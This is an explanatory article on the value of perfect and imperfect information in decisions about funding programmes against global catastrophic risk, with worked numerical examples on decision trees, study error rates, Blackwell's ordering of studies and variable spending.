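# Perfect and imperfect information in decisions about catastrophic risk: the value of learning whether the risk is high or low

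## The decision and the terms needed to describe it

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before making a choice, and it is the most they should pay to learn it. The idea applies to any choice under uncertainty, and is particularly useful for catastrophic risks because the people who could pay to reduce such a risk often do not know how large it is.

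Suppose a government could fund a programme against some global catastrophe, for example by storing enough food to carry people through several failed harvests or building a spacecraft that can push an asteroid off course. The programme is expensive and lowers the probability of catastrophe. It is worth funding if that probability is high to begin with, but if the probability is low, the money would do more good elsewhere. The government does not know which is the case. It can fund the programme now, turn it down now, or pay for research into the size of the risk and decide when the results are in.

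The *risk level* is the probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything new. In reality it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the simplest version of the problem allows only two values, high and low. Two values are enough to show how research can be worth its cost.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies the term "global catastrophic risk" to events that could seriously damage or end human civilisation as a whole, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. For his calculations, he counts an event as a global catastrophe only if its consequences exceed a threshold. He acknowledges that this is a simplification. Harm comes in all sizes, people disagree about how much of it makes a global catastrophe, and nobody knows how large a loss of food production, for instance, a society can absorb before it breaks down. Lowering the threshold raises the risk level because more events count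 as catastrophes. Deflecting asteroids reduces the risk by making impacts rarer, while a food store can't prevent an impact but may reduce the risk by keeping the consequences below the threshold.

People learn the level of ordinary risks by trial and error. Insurers count house fires, and engineers wait for parts to fail and then change the design. This doesn't work for global catastrophes, because no global civilisation has yet collapsed, so there are no cases to count, and the first collapse might leave nobody able to use the lesson. A century without catastrophe is also weak evidence of the risk level, since it is likely whether the yearly risk is small or ten times smaller. Barrett adds that when events are rare or unprecedented, the lack of data tends to bring bias as well as uncertainty. Researchers therefore have to estimate the risk indirectly, by counting the asteroids that telescopes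 can see, studying craters from past impacts, or modelling how much soot a nuclear war would put into the atmosphere.

### Prior, posterior and expected value

The risk level can't be worked out by counting past cases, so the decision-maker starts from a judgement about it. The *prior* is the probability they give to the high risk level before any research, and the *posterior* is the probability they give to it after seeing the results. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each level by the probability of the study's result at that level, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one. A result that is about equally likely at both levels leaves the posterior close to the prior, while one that is very unlikely at one level but not at the other moves it a long way.

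The prior is thus a probability about a probability, which Barrett concedes can be confusing. Someone who has to choose today can avoid the confusion by averaging the high and low levels, weighting each by its prior probability, and acting on the average. This works because, as Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) show in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, only the mean of an unknown quantity matters to the choice when the value of each option changes linearly with that quantity.

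The value of research depends on how uncertain the risk is, as well as on the average risk. Suppose two foundations both put the average risk at the same figure, but the first is quite sure of it, while the second thinks the true risk is either far higher or far lower. Both should make the same choice if they have to choose now, but only the second has much to gain from finding out more.

Options can be compared by their *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. This requires a common scale for the outcomes. Raiffa and Schlaifer use utility, a numerical score for how much the decision-maker prefers one outcome to another, and note that the scale need not be money and could be patients cured or hours of work. Catastrophes are hard to value on any such scale. Barrett thinks published estimates of their cost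 differ too much to use, and measures risk reduction per dollar instead.

### Reading a decision tree

A decision tree diagrams the problem from left to right. A square marks a point where the decision-maker chooses, and a circle marks a chance event. Each path ends in an outcome, to which the analyst assigns a value. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe the problem as a game of four moves against a fictitious opponent called "chance". The decision-maker picks an experiment, or none; chance supplies its result; the decision-maker picks an act; and chance supplies the true state of the world. In the government's case, the experiment is the research, the act is to fund the programme or not, and the state of the world is the risk level.

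In the decision tree, chance settles the risk level last because the tree follows the order in which the decision-maker finds things out. Someone who funds a programme without knowing the risk level finds it out afterwards, if ever. The order is the same even if the risk level was fixed before the decision, as the number of asteroids crossing the Earth's path was long before any government discussed it.

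The analyst solves the tree from right to left, because nobody can tell whether research is worth having until they know what they would do with each possible result. Starting from the outcomes, the analyst averages the values of the branches at each circle, weighted by probability. At each square, they keep the best branch and strike out the rest. They carry the resulting values leftwards until they reach the first square, where the decision-maker can compare doing research with going without. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this "averaging out and folding back".

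Barrett's tree for the high-or-low problem begins with a square, where the decision-maker chooses whether to conduct research. If they do not, they reach another square, where they choose whether to invest in reducing the risk, and then a circle, where the risk turns out to be high or low. If they do conduct research, they learn the risk level first and then reach one of two squares, one for a high risk and one for a low risk, so they can invest at one and decline at the other.

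Both halves of the tree end in the same four situations: the risk is high or low, and someone is either reducing it or leaving it alone. Research doesn't change the options or the probabilities of the two risk levels. In this picture, it only moves the choice from before the risk level is discovered to after, so any gain from research has to come from that change of order.

In Barrett's diagram, research always finds the truth, but real studies can be wrong. A *miss* is a "low" result when the risk is high, and a *false alarm* is a "high" result when the risk is low. The university lecture *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) shows that drawing a source that can be wrong takes an extra layer. The diagram has a circle for the report, then a square for the choice, then a second circle for the true state, where the posterior replaces the prior.

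| Research before the choice | Order of steps |
|---|---|
| None | Choice, then risk level |
| Perfect | Risk level, then choice |
| Imperfect | Report, then choice, then risk level |

### The value of perfect and imperfect information

The *default choice* is the option with the highest expected value under the prior, which is what the decision-maker would choose without further research. It is the baseline for every measure of the value of information.

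The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the truth about an uncertain matter before choosing, compared with choosing now. Write $a$ for the choice, $s$ for the risk level, $p(s)$ for the prior probability of that level and $U(a,s)$ for the value of making choice $a$ when the level is $s$. Then

$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_s p(s)\,\max_a U(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,U(a,s)$$

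The second term is the value of the default choice, found by averaging each option's value over the risk levels and then taking the highest average. The first term is found by taking the value of the best option at each risk level and then averaging over the levels. The formula has the same structure as the tree, with "max" for the squares and the sum for the circles.

The *expected value of imperfect information* (EVII) is the expected gain from seeing a result that may be wrong before choosing. Write $z$ for the result of the study, $p(z)$ for the probability of getting it and $p(s \mid z)$ for the posterior once it is in:

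$$\text{EVII} = \sum_z p(z)\,\max_a \sum_s p(s \mid z)\,U(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,U(a,s)$$

With imperfect information, the decision-maker chooses the best option for each possible report from the study and averages the expected values over the reports. The expected value of imperfect information (EVII) ranges from zero, when the study is pure noise and every posterior equals the prior, to the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), when the study always reveals the truth.

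Raiffa and Schlaifer also show that the gain comes only from cases where the default choice turns out to be wrong. If the default turns out to be right, the decision-maker does what they would have done anyway and gains nothing. If it turns out to be wrong, they switch, and the gain is the difference in value between the better option and the default at that risk level. EVPI is the average of these gains, including the zeros, so it is also the expected loss from acting in ignorance. Even an excellent scientific study therefore has no value for a given decision if none of its possible results would change what the decision-maker does.

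Neither formula subtracts the cost of the research. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract it separately and call the result the expected net gain. A study that costs more than the EVPI is not worth buying, however accurate it is. Deciding whether a cheaper study is worth buying requires calculating the EVII, which means estimating how often the study would miss a high risk and how often it would raise a false alarm.

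Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the values of perfect and imperfect information in 1961, calling the latter the expected value of sample information. They made no strong claim to be first, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces the related argument that free evidence is always worth having to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. The engineer Ronald Howard took up the subject in a 1966 article, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard objected that the measure of information in Claude Shannon's theory depends only on probabilities, so losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. He proposed asking what one would pay a clairvoyant to reveal the unknown. No experiment on the same question can be worth more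 than that amount, and Howard compared it to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine against which engineers judge real ones.

Game theorists use "perfect information" in another sense. They say a game has perfect information if its rules let every player know all the earlier moves when making a move. Chess has perfect information, but poker does not, because the players hide their cards. A chess player can have perfect information in this sense without knowing who will win. In decision theory, the phrase means knowing the true state of the world, which a decision-maker might pay to learn.

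### The risk level and the event

In decisions about catastrophic risk, perfect information can mean knowing how probable the catastrophe is (information about the level) or knowing whether it will happen (information about the event). The two are easy to confuse. A government with perfect information about the level may know for certain that the risk is high and still, most of the time, see no catastrophe.

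In Barrett's decision tree, the unknown is the level of risk. At the end of each branch, the risk is high or low and has been reduced or not, but nobody yet knows whether the catastrophe will happen. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, which is about testing chemicals for toxicity, likewise defines perfect information as knowing how large a chemical's risk is before choosing what to do about it. In Doss-Gollin's example, a person deciding whether to take an umbrella knows the probability of rain from the start, and perfect information means knowing whether it will rain. The formula for EVPI is the same in all three cases, but $s$ is the level of risk in the first two and the event itself in the third.

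Suppose the programme would avert the same share of catastrophes at either risk level, and would be well worth its cost if a catastrophe were certain. Someone who knew whether a catastrophe would happen unless they acted would fund the programme only if it would, and would have no further use for the risk level. Information about the event is therefore worth at least as much as information about the level, and often a good deal more, because it spares the decision-maker the cost of the programme when the risk is high but no catastrophe would have happened.

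*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* uses the term "expected value of *partial* perfect information" for the value of learning just one of several unknowns in a model. EVPI is the value of learning all of them. If the unknowns include both the risk level and whether the event occurs, a perfect study of the risk level gives only partial perfect information. An EVPI figure for a catastrophic risk is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unknowns it covers.

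Research can seldom show whether a catastrophe will happen. Asteroids are the closest to an exception, because astronomers can calculate their orbits far ahead. Barrett treats the risk from asteroids as practically zero because the US National Research Council found that none of the objects detected so far has a significant chance of hitting the Earth within a century. Nobody can predict a nuclear war in this way, so research on nuclear war provides information about the level of risk instead.

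## The high-or-low tree worked through with numbers

Barrett draws the high-or-low tree without probabilities or costs, so it shows the order of events but not the value of research. Made-up numbers can show how to calculate that value. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, where a unit is a billion dollars or whatever else the decision-maker uses to compare catastrophes with budgets. Without new action, the probability of catastrophe is 10% at the high risk level and 0.1% at the low one. The programme halves that probability at either level and costs 20 units.

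At the high level, doing nothing leaves an expected loss of 100 units, which is 10% of 1,000. The programme cuts this to 50 and costs 20, for a total of 70, so funding it gains 30 units. At the low level, doing nothing leaves an expected loss of 1 unit. The programme saves half a unit but still costs 20, so funding it leaves the decision-maker 19.5 units worse off.

| Risk level | Expected loss without the programme | Expected loss with it, including its cost | Net gain from funding |
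|---|---|---|---|
| High (10%) | 100 | 50 + 20 = 70 | +30 |
| Low (0.1%) | 1 | 0.5 + 20 = 20.5 | −19.5 |

Write $q$ for the prior. Without further research, the expected net gain from funding is $30q - 19.5(1-q)$. It is zero at the break-even probability:

$$q^* = \frac{19.5}{30 + 19.5} \approx 0.394$$

Someone who puts the probability that the risk is high above about 39% should fund the programme. At 40% they think the risk is probably low, but they should still fund it, because wrongly rejecting the programme loses 30 units and wrongly funding it loses only 19.5. Using the average risk gives the same threshold. Halving a probability of $p$ saves $500p$ units, which exceeds the programme's cost of 20 when $p$ is above 4%, and the average of the two risk levels, weighted by the prior, is 4% when the prior is 39.4%.

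### Solving the tree at two priors

A decision-maker with a 20% prior that the risk is high has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8 units if they turn the programme down and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20.5 = 30.4 units if they fund it. Without research, they would therefore turn it down. If research let them learn the risk level first, they would fund the programme only when the risk is high, and their expected loss would be 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 1 = 14.8 units. The EVPI is therefore 20.8 − 14.8 = 6 units.

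A quicker way to calculate the EVPI is to find the expected loss from a wrong default. At this prior, the default is wrong only if the risk is high, which has a probability of 20%, and the mistake loses 30 units. The EVPI is therefore 0.2 × 30 = 6 units, as before.

At a prior of 60% that the risk is high, the default choice is to fund. There is a 40% chance that the risk is low, in which case funding is a mistake that loses 19.5 units. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 40% of 19.5, or 7.8 units.

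| | Prior of 20% | Prior of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if they do not fund | 20.8 | 60.4 |
| Expected loss if they fund | 30.4 | 50.2 |
| Default choice | Do not fund | Fund |
| Expected loss with perfect information | 14.8 | 42.4 |
| EVPI | 6 | 7.8 |

### Why perfect information is worth most when the choice is closest

The shortcut works at any prior:

$$\text{EVPI}(q) = \begin{cases} 30q & \text{if } q \le q^* \\ 19.5(1-q) & \text{if } q \ge q^* \end{cases}$$

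The EVPI rises linearly from zero at $q = 0$ to a peak of about 11.8 at the break-even probability, then falls linearly to zero at $q = 1$. It is zero at both ends because someone who is already certain of the risk level has nothing to learn.

The EVPI peaks at a prior of about 39%, not at 50%, where the decision-maker is least sure of the risk level. It falls to 9.75 at 50% because funding is already ahead by 5.25 units on average, and research is less likely to overturn a choice with a clear lead. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) cites a 1974 proof by Gould that greater uncertainty in the prior does not always make information more valuable. The fall in EVPI between 39% and 50% is an example.

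The peak at indifference also occurs with other numbers. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* proves that the value of an information source, measured in utility, is highest when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options and falls as they prefer one more strongly. The proof covers any utility function under mild conditions.

The same peak appears in weather forecasters' cost-loss model, in which a user can pay a fixed cost to avoid a larger loss from bad weather. According to *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023), a forecast is always most valuable to users whose ratio of cost to loss equals the frequency of the event. In the high-or-low tree, the matching ratio is the break-even probability. Funding loses 19.5 units when the risk is low and gains 49.5 units more than that when the risk is high, so the break-even probability is 19.5/49.5,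 or about 0.39.

The shape of the curve matters when experts disagree about the prior. Suppose one group puts it at 20% and another at 60%, and the decision-maker thinks anything in between is also defensible. The EVPI is 6 at one end of this range and 7.8 at the other, but it reaches 11.8 in between. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that the EVPI is always a concave function of the prior, so its lowest value over such a range is always at one of the ends, while its highest may be somewhere inside. Research that would settle the disagreement can therefore be worth more than either group would pay for it.

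### Why no study can be worth more than the truth

In the earlier notation, for any result $z$ of a study,

$$\max_a \sum_s p(s \mid z)\,U(a,s) \;\le\; \sum_s p(s \mid z)\,\max_a U(a,s)$$

$$\sum_z p(z)\max_a \sum_s p(s \mid z)\,U(a,s) \;\le\; \sum_s p(s)\,\max_a U(a,s)$$

The left side of the first line is the value of the best single choice after seeing $z$. The right side is the value of choosing separately at each risk level, which can't be lower, because the decision-maker could make the same choice at both. The second line averages the first over all the results the study might give, since the posteriors average to the prior. Subtracting the value of the default choice from both sides gives EVII ≤ EVPI.

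EVII can't be negative either, since the decision-maker can always ignore the result and stick with the default. Both limits assume that the study changes nothing except what the decision-maker knows. They may fail if, for example, other people react to the news that the study is under way.

A study can be worth as much as perfect information without measuring the risk exactly. Suppose the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the only decision is still whether to pay 20 units to halve it. A study that showed only whether the risk is above or below 4% would be enough, because nothing else about the risk affects the choice.

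### What an imperfect study is worth

Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time at either risk level. With a prior of 20%, the probability of a "high" result is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Half of those results are correct and half are false alarms, so the posterior after a "high" result is 50%. This is above the break-even probability, so the decision-maker funds the programme and gains 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 19.5 = 5.25 units on average. After a "low" result the posterior is about 6%, and they keep to the default. The study changes their choice 32% of the time, so its EVII is 0.32 × 5.25 = 1.68 units, just over a quarter of the EVPI.

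A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing at this prior. A "high" result raises the probability of the high level from 20% to 27%, which is still below the 39% threshold, so the decision-maker turns the programme down whatever the result.

| Accuracy at both levels | Posterior after "high" | Posterior after "low" | EVII at a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure noise) | 20% | 20% | 0 |
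| 60% | 27% | 14% | 0 |
| 70% | 37% | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 6% | 1.68 |
| 90% | 69% | 3% | 3.84 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 6 |

If the study has accuracy $r$, acting on a "high" result gains $0.2 \times 30 \times r = 6r$ from correct results and loses $0.8 \times 19.5 \times (1-r) = 15.6(1-r)$ from false alarms. These are equal at $r = 15.6/21.6$, or about 72%. Below this accuracy the study is worth nothing, so improving it helps only if the improvement takes it past that point. Above it, each extra percentage point is worth about 0.22 units.

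A decision-maker who always followed the 60% study would do 2.64 units worse on average than if they had never seen it. Forecasters can measure such losses with a score called relative economic value, which *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses to test a system for predicting extreme rainfall. The score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for the best choice based on past frequencies alone, and negative for a user who does worse than that. When the user makes the best use of the forecast, the score equals EVII divided by EVPI. The 80% study scores 0.28 at the 20% prior.

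*Using Decision Trees to Teach Value of Information Concepts* (Jablonowski, 2008) works through a similar threshold for engineering students. A project has a 15% chance of earning $500 and otherwise loses $100, so the default is not to invest. Perfect information is worth $75. Forecasts are worth $12 if predictions of success come true one time in five. If those predictions came true less than one time in six, no forecast would justify investing, and the forecasts would be worth nothing. Jablonowski notes that students commonly expect information to always add value.

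The break-even accuracy depends on the prior. When the prior equals the break-even probability, any study more accurate than chance has some value, and the 60% study is worth about 2.4 units. The 60% study has value when the prior is between about 30% and 49%, and the 80% study has value when it is between about 14% and 72%.

Doctors use the same idea to decide whether to test a patient before treating them. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one. The range between them, where the doctor should test, is narrower when the test is costly or risky. If the 80% study costs 1 unit, it is worth buying only for priors between about 18% and 68%.

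Several studies that are worthless on their own can be worth something together. Suppose three research groups each carry out a 60% study and their errors are independent. If all three results are "high", the posterior at a 20% prior is about 46%, enough to justify funding, and the three studies together are worth 0.3 units. Two would still be worth nothing, because even two "high" results would leave the posterior at 36%. The independence assumption matters a lot, because groups that rely on the same data or model would tend to make the same mistakes, and a third "high" result would then add little.

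### A large EVPI does not justify a particular study

At the 20% prior, a study costing 3 units must be right about 86% of the time to break even, even though the EVPI is 6 units. At the same price, a study that is right 80% of the time would lose 1.32 units on average.

Bickel gives the example of an oil company that is thinking of drilling a well with an expected profit of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the profit would be worth almost $4 million. A seismic survey, whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true profit, costs $2 million. By Bickel's formula, the survey is worth about $0.83 million to a company that cares only about expected profit. It is worth about $1.26 million to the company in the example, which dislikes risk, but that is still well below the price. Bickel therefore rejects the arguments that the survey must be worthwhile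 because it costs less than the EVPI, and that it must be worth half as much as perfect information because the correlation is 0.5.

People calculate the EVPI anyway because it requires only the prior and the value of each outcome, not a study's error rates, which can be hard to estimate before anyone has done the research. Barrett calculates only the EVPI and accepts that people cannot use it to predict how valuable a specific piece of research will be.

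### Misses and false alarms

The hypothetical studies so far make both kinds of error equally often. Many real studies don't, because researchers who demand strong evidence before reporting a high risk raise fewer false alarms but miss more high risks. We can compare a study that misses 30% of high risks and never raises a false alarm with one that catches every high risk but raises a false alarm for 30% of low ones.

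| Study | EVII at a prior of 20% | EVII at a prior of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% misses, no false alarms | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| No misses, 30% false alarms | 1.32 | 5.46 |
| 20% misses, 20% false alarms | 1.68 | 2.64 |

At the 20% prior, the study with misses is worth more than three times as much as the study with false alarms. A single miss is still the worse error, with a loss of 30 units against 19.5, because it leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe in place while a false alarm only wastes money. But without a study, the decision-maker would not fund the programme at this prior, so a miss doesn't change what they do. A false alarm leads them to fund it when they would have been right not to. Low risks are also four times as common as high ones at this prior, so false alarms have more chances to occur.

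At the 60% prior, the decision-maker would fund the programme by default, so the comparison reverses. A false alarm doesn't change their decision, but a miss leads them to drop the programme when they need it.

For a study that misses a share $m$ of high risks and raises false alarms for a share $f$ of low ones, the value is

$$\text{EVII} = \text{EVPI} - 30qm - 19.5(1-q)f$$

or zero if the right side is negative. (This assumes that a "high" result is more likely when the risk is high than when it is low.) The last two terms are the expected costs of misses and of false alarms. A percentage point of either costs the same when $30q = 19.5(1-q)$, which is the break-even condition again. Below the break-even probability false alarms cost more, and above it misses do.

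The default also determines which error can make a study worthless. Below the break-even probability, a study without false alarms loses value in proportion to its misses. Even one that missed 90% of high risks would keep a tenth of the EVPI, because its rare "high" results would always be right. At the 20% prior, a study without misses becomes worthless once it raises false alarms for about 38% of low risks. At the 60% prior, misses are the error that can remove all the value, and a study without false alarms becomes worthless once it misses about 43% of high risks.

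In Doss-Gollin's umbrella example, the default is to act, as it is with the 60% prior. The probability of rain is 30%, carrying the umbrella costs $5 and getting soaked costs $50. The forecast misses 10% of rainy days and gives false alarms on 20% of dry ones. False alarms are almost five times as frequent as misses, but they subtract only $0.70 from the EVPI of $3.50, while misses subtract $1.35, so the forecast is worth $1.45.

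Researchers can often trade one error for the other by changing how much evidence they require for a "high" result. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) estimates the value of warnings of ice on roads. The expected cost of relying on them depends, as in the tree, on the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the frequency of ice. The estimates use the warning threshold that would have served each type of user best, so they are upper limits, and a road authority that had to fix a threshold in advance could get less. The high-or-low tree suggests requiring strong evidence for whichever result would change the decision, which is "high" for someone who would otherwise do nothing and "low" for someone who would otherwise act.

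### Blackwell's ordering of studies

Whether a study with misses is better than one with false alarms depends on the prior. But for some pairs of studies, everyone can agree on which is better, and the mathematician David Blackwell showed in 1951 which pairs these are.

One study is a *garbling* of another if someone could reproduce it by adding noise to the other study's results, without collecting new data. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) describes Blackwell's theorem as linking two ways of comparing studies, by their value in decisions and by the noise they contain. In the version in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), study Q is a garbling of study P if and only if every decision-maker who uses Bayes' rule does at least as well with P as with Q, whatever they have to decide.

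The 60% study is a garbling of the 80% study. Someone with the 80% study's results could reverse one in three of them at random, and the altered results would be right 60% of the time. So nobody should prefer the 60% study at the same price, whatever their prior or the cost of the programme.

*Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) writes the condition as a matrix equation, $E' = GE$. The columns of $E$ and $E'$ hold the probabilities of each study's results at each risk level. $G$ describes the added noise and is a matrix of non-negative numbers whose columns add up to one. Turning the study with misses into the one with false alarms would require changing every "low" result to "high", because any "low" result could be a miss. That would also raise a false alarm for every low risk. Going the other way would require removing all the false alarms, which is possible only by changing every "high" result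 to "low", including the correct ones. Neither study is a garbling of the other, so by the theorem each must be better for some decisions.

An overall error rate can't replace this comparison. At the 60% prior, the study with 30% misses and no false alarms is wrong 18% of the time. The study with 20% of each is wrong 20% of the time but is worth slightly more, 2.64 units against 2.4, because some of its errors are false alarms, which do less harm than misses.

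Blackwell's theorem also implies the upper limit on a study's value. Every study is a garbling of perfect information, since someone who knew the truth could reproduce the study's results by adding its errors. Pure noise is a garbling of every study. The value of any study therefore lies between zero and the EVPI, which is how Doss-Gollin derives the two limits.

### Learning whether the catastrophe will happen

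At the 20% prior, the EVPI of 6 units is the value of learning whether the risk is high or low. An oracle that could reveal whether the catastrophe would happen if nobody acted would be worth more, even if it couldn't reveal whether the programme would prevent it. The probability that the catastrophe would happen is the average risk, 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 2.08%. If the oracle reveals that it would happen, the programme has an even chance of averting a loss of 1,000 units, so funding it has an expected gain of 500 − 20 = 480 units. If the oracle reveals that it wouldn't, the decision-maker doesn't fund the programme. The oracle is therefore worth 2.08% of 480, or about 10 units.

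The gap is wider at the 60% prior, where information about the event is worth about 18.8 units and information about the level is worth about 7.8. At that prior, the decision-maker would pay for the programme by default, although the catastrophe would happen only about 6% of the time. Knowing in advance whether it will happen saves them the cost in the other 94% of cases.

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, calculate the value of information for an engineer choosing between three systems that protect against an extreme load, such as a flood. Learning everything about the systems and about how the loads vary would be worth €0.92 million. Learning the largest future load as well would raise this to €2.3 million, because the engineer could then pick the weakest system that would survive it. Nobody can know the future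 load, so Straub and colleagues consider the larger figure misleading and recommend reporting the smaller one.

Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Value of Information* that data on only one unknown can't be worth more than perfect knowledge of that unknown. An imperfect study of the risk level at the 20% prior can therefore be worth at most 6 units. Quoting 10 as the ceiling could make a study that costs more than 6 units look worth buying.

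### When information about the level is worth nothing

Learning the risk level has value only because the programme is worth funding at one level and not at the other. If the two levels were instead 10% and 5%, both would be above 4%. The programme would gain 30 units at one and 5 at the other, so the decision-maker should fund it without finding out which is true. If the levels were 3% and 0.1%, the programme would lose money at both and they should turn it down. The EVPI is zero in both cases at every prior, even though the higher level in the second case is thirty times the lower. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would still be valuable, because its answer could change the decision.

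In the example from Straub and colleagues, the engineer would choose the middle of the three systems by default. Learning the exact strength of the strongest system would be worth nothing, because that system costs more and no finding about its strength would lead the engineer to switch to it. Learning the exact strength of the weakest system would be worth €459,000, more than learning any other single fact about the systems or the pattern of loads, because that system is cheaper and might prove strong enough. So the option most worth studying may be one the decision-maker would currently reject.

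The cost of the programme matters in the same way. With risk levels of 10% and 0.1%, halving the risk saves 50 units at the high level and half a unit at the low one. A programme that costs less than half a unit is worth funding without any research, and one that costs more than 50 is never worth funding. Between those limits, at the 20% prior, the EVPI is highest for a programme costing 10.4 units, where it is about 7.9. If the programme costs less than that, learning that the risk is low saves less money, and if it costs more, funding it when the risk is high brings a smaller net gain. This holds only if the decision-maker must fund the whole programme or none of it. If they can choose how much to spend, the best amount may differ between two risk levels that both justify some spending, so learning the level can be worth paying for.

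## How much to invest when the starting risk is unknown

Many programmes against catastrophe come in different sizes. A government can store food for three months or three years, and astronomers can search for asteroids with one telescope or five. Suppose the decision-maker can spend any amount $x$, and that spending multiplies the risk by $e^{-x/10}$. About 7 units halve the risk and another 7 halve it again, so each unit achieves less than the one before. A catastrophe still costs 1,000 units, and its probability without any spending is still 10% at the high risk level and 0.1% at the low one. At a risk level of $p$, the expected loss plus the spending comes to

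$$C(x,p) = 1000\,p\,e^{-x/10} + x$$

Each extra unit of spending removes about a tenth of the remaining expected loss. It pays for itself as long as that loss is above 10 units, which means as long as the risk is above 1%. The best amount is whatever brings the risk down to 1%:

$$x^*(p) = \begin{cases} 10\ln(100p) & \text{if } p > 1\% \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best amount to spend is 23.0 units if the risk is known to be high and nothing if it is known to be low, because a low risk is already below 1%. With a 20% prior probability that the risk is high, the average risk is 2.08% and the best amount is 7.3 units.

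| Spending | Expected total cost if the risk is high | If it is low | Average at a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 20.8 |
| 7.3 | 55.4 | 7.8 | 17.3 |
| 23.0 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 25.1 |

Spending 7.3 units is the best choice for someone who doesn't know whether the risk is high or low, but someone who knew would spend a different amount. If the risk is high, spending 7.3 units leaves a 4.8% chance of catastrophe, and if the risk is low, almost all the money is wasted.

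### Only the average risk matters

For any fixed amount of spending, the total cost rises linearly with $p$, so its expected value depends only on the average of $p$, as in Raiffa and Schlaifer's result about linear values. A foundation that is certain the risk is 2.08% should spend 7.3 units, and so should one that gives a 20% probability to 10% and an 80% probability to 0.1%. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore no reason to spend extra for safety or to hold back until the facts are clearer, unless more information is coming.

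Averaging the best amounts instead of the risks gives 20% of 23.0, or 4.6 units, which is too little.

The result also requires spending to work equally well at both levels. It may not, for example if a risk is high because nobody knows how to control it. If spending were half as effective at the high level, so that it took about 14 units to halve the risk there, the best amount at the 20% prior would fall from 7.3 units to 1.4. The decision-maker would then have to average the risk reductions at the two levels, because the average risk would no longer be enough to determine the best amount.

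### Why learning the level is worth 9.9 units

With perfect information, the second foundation would spend 23.0 units if the risk is high and nothing if it is low, for an expected total cost of 0.2 × 33.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 7.4 units. Without that information, the expected total cost is 17.3 units, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is about 9.9 units.

The EVPI depends on the shape of the minimum-cost function, which gives the lowest total cost a decision-maker who knows the risk can achieve. This cost is $1000p$ up to a risk of 1%, and $10 + 10\ln(100p)$ above that. It rises steeply at first and then more slowly. Going from no risk to 1% adds 10 units, but going from 9% to 10% adds only about 1, because the decision-maker can remove most of the extra risk cheaply.

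Jensen's inequality is the rule that when a curve bends downwards like this one, the average of its heights at two points is lower than its height at the average point. The curve's heights at risks of 0.1% and 10% are 1 and 33.0. With a 20% prior probability of the high risk, their weighted average is 7.4, which is the expected cost for someone who learns the risk level before spending. The height at the average risk of 2.08% is 17.3, which is the expected cost for someone who doesn't. The EVPI is the difference between these two expected costs.

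*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) gives an example in which the curve bends the other way. A benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at a discount rate of 2% a year and about $2 at 4%. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected value is $8, compared with about $5 at the average rate of 3%.

Each amount of spending gives a straight line, and the minimum-cost function is the lowest of these lines at each level of risk, so it can't bend upwards. The fixed programme has only two lines, and the same one is lowest at 10% and at 5%, so telling those levels apart was worth nothing. When spending can vary, the best amounts are 23.0 units at 10% and 16.1 units at 5%. If the two levels are equally likely, learning which is right is worth about 0.6 units. The value is small because spending a few units too many or too few raises the expected cost only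 slightly.

### The first bit of information is worth almost nothing

The 60% study had no value for the fixed programme at the 20% prior, but it is worth about 0.47 units when the decision-maker can choose how much to spend, because both of its results change that amount. They spend 10.3 units after a "high" result and 4.1 after a "low" one. With the 80% study, they spend 16.2 units after a "high" result and nothing after a "low" one.

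| Accuracy at both levels | EVII, fixed programme | EVII, variable spending |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0 | 1.95 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 4.30 |
| 90% | 3.84 | 6.96 |
| 100% | 6 | 9.92 |

Reducing the risk is also much cheaper here, which affects the size of the figures in the last column. The weaker studies have value because a small change in belief justifies a small change in spending, not because of the lower cost.

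Even so, the value grows slowly at first. Raising the accuracy from 50% to 51% adds about 0.005 units, while raising it from 59% to 60% adds about 0.09. For a study only slightly better than chance, the EVII is roughly $46d^2$, where $d$ is the accuracy minus one half. The EVII depends on the square of $d$ because total cost is nearly flat around the best amount of spending, so a tiny correction to spending saves very little.

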